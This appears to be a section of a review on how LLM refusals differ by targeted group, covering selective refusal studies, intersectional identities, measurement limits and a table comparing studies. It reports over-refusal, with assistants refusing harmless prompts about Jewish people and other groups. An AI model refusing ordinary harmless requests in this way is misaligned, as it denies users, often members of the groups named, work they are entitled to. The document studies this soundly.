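Tests of finished assistants can reveal gaps that deserve attention if the tester is clear about which groups they affect. For *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) wrote 800 templates for harmful requests, such as a blog post arguing that a group doesn't deserve good healthcare. They filled in 41 groups and sent the prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

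On average, the assistants refused most often when the target was transgender people, Mexicans or Jews, and least often when it was men, women, Americans, Canadians, the French or Taoists. For these requests, a refusal protects the target, so a lower refusal rate for Taoists means the assistants write more abuse about them. It doesn't show how the assistants treat Taoist users.

The same habit can be bad for users. Al Hasan and Biswas found unusually many refusals of harmless prompts about Jewish people, including one that expressed pride in being Jewish. An assistant that becomes more cautious whenever a prompt mentions Jews may block more antisemitic requests, but also more of the harmless things Jewish users write about themselves. Testers need both antisemitic and harmless prompts to detect this.

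### Combining two identities

Khorramrouz and Levy also tested 24 intersectional groups, such as Mexican transgender men, on half of the templates. They built these groups from the identities with the highest and lowest refusal rates.

When both identities had high refusal rates, the rate for the combination usually fell between the two, which is lower than if their effects added up. Suppose assistants refuse 60% of requests on average, 70% of those about Mexicans and 75% of those about transgender men. If the effects added up, assistants would refuse 85% of requests about Mexican transgender men, but under the usual pattern they would refuse between 70% and 75%.

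A ceiling effect can't fully explain this, because it would keep the combined rate from rising but wouldn't push it below the higher of the two rates. Regression to the mean may explain a little of it, since the researchers chose identities with extreme rates.

When only one identity in a combination had a high refusal rate, the combination's rate depended on which identity it was. Adding a transgender identity to a nationality or religion with a low refusal rate often raised the rate considerably, and in GPT-4o some combinations had higher rates than transgender people in general. Combining a nationality or religion that had a high refusal rate with "men" or "women" usually gave a rate between the two, though Mexican women were an exception. Testing only the 41 single groups would have missed these differences.

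### What finished models can't reveal

Without a baseline, none of this shows whether safety training created the gaps, widened them or narrowed them. Khorramrouz and Levy did compare Gemini with all its adjustable safety filters off and with all of them set to block content very likely to be unsafe, and found no significant difference in the overall mix of refusals and answers. That comparison gives little evidence about the rest of Gemini's safety training, and the mix for particular groups could have changed even though the overall mix was similar.

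The gaps also depend on how testers mark the responses. Khorramrouz and Levy's automatic marking identified full refusals very well but often confused full compliance with answers that added a disclaimer, so their results for full refusals are the most reliable. They ran each test only once.

Al Hasan and Biswas had a similar problem measuring harmful answers. One judge model labelled 0.11% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to toxic prompts in ToxiGen, a collection of statements about different groups, as harmful, while another labelled 1.12% as harmful. The reported rates for individual groups range from 0.04% for prompts about Muslims to 0.20% for prompts about women. The judges differ by more than this range, so another judge might rank the groups differently. The judges agreed closely on over-refusal, so the gaps between groups on that measure are more reliable.

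A group with a larger share of toxic prompts will usually have a higher overall refusal rate. Al Hasan and Biswas correct for this by giving every group the same mix of toxic and harmless prompts. The correction changed some groups' rates by up to 1.2 points for Llama-3-8B and 2.2 for the European model Teuken. It doesn't adjust for differences in how blatant the groups' toxic prompts are.

Comparing successive releases is a poor substitute for a baseline. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that refusal habits are stable within a model family and that training after pretraining shapes them more than architecture does. But refusal rates on ToxiGen's harmless prompts varied considerably within the Llama family, from 6.6% for Llama-2-7B to 17.1% for Llama-3-8B and 8.6% for Llama-3.1-8B. New releases can also differ in their pretraining, so even a steady trend wouldn't isolate the effect of safety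 training.

### The studies compared

The verdicts in the table describe the gap between groups, regardless of how the overall rate changed. The table also includes two before-and-after studies from earlier sections, by Neuwinger and colleagues and by Ryan and colleagues. The only study in the table with intersectional groups has no baseline from before training.

| Study | Baseline | Intervention | Groups | Outcome | Verdict |
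|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zahraei and colleagues | Olmo 3 base model and later checkpoints | Each stage of alignment training | Nationalities the model had to adopt | Refusals of sensitive questions | Unknown, because there are no country results by stage |
| Kim and colleagues, prompt filters | No filter | One of three filters | Varieties of English in the prompt | Harmless prompts blocked, harmful prompts missed | Widened for some dialects, in directions that depend on the filter |
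| Kim and colleagues, image guardrails | Images without protection | PromptGuard or Safe Latent Diffusion | Varieties of English in the prompt | Over-censored harmless images | Widened by PromptGuard, nearly unchanged by Safe Latent Diffusion |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama 3 70B base model | Alignment training as a whole | "Black" and "white" | Stereotyped answers | Narrowed for explicit prompts, widened for implicit ones |
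| Barnhart and colleagues | Llama 3 8B and Mistral base models | Preference tuning, sometimes after supervised fine-tuning | Speakers of African American and standard English | Traits and jobs linked with each dialect | Little change in hidden associations, but no margin for calling them preserved |
| Khorramrouz and Levy | None from before training | None, apart from switching on Gemini's filters | 41 single and 24 intersectional targets of abuse | Refusals of harmful requests | Gaps exist, change unknown |
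| Al Hasan and Biswas | None | None | People mentioned in the prompt | Over-refusal and harmful answers | Gaps exist, change unknown |
| Neuwinger and colleagues | Open assistants | Further safety fine-tuning | Languages of the request | Harmful answers and over-refusal | For Olmo 3, narrowed for harmful answers, reversed for over-refusal |
| Ryan and colleagues | Llama 2 and Mistral base models | Alignment training as a whole | American, Indian and Nigerian English | Accuracy in a guessing game | Widened |
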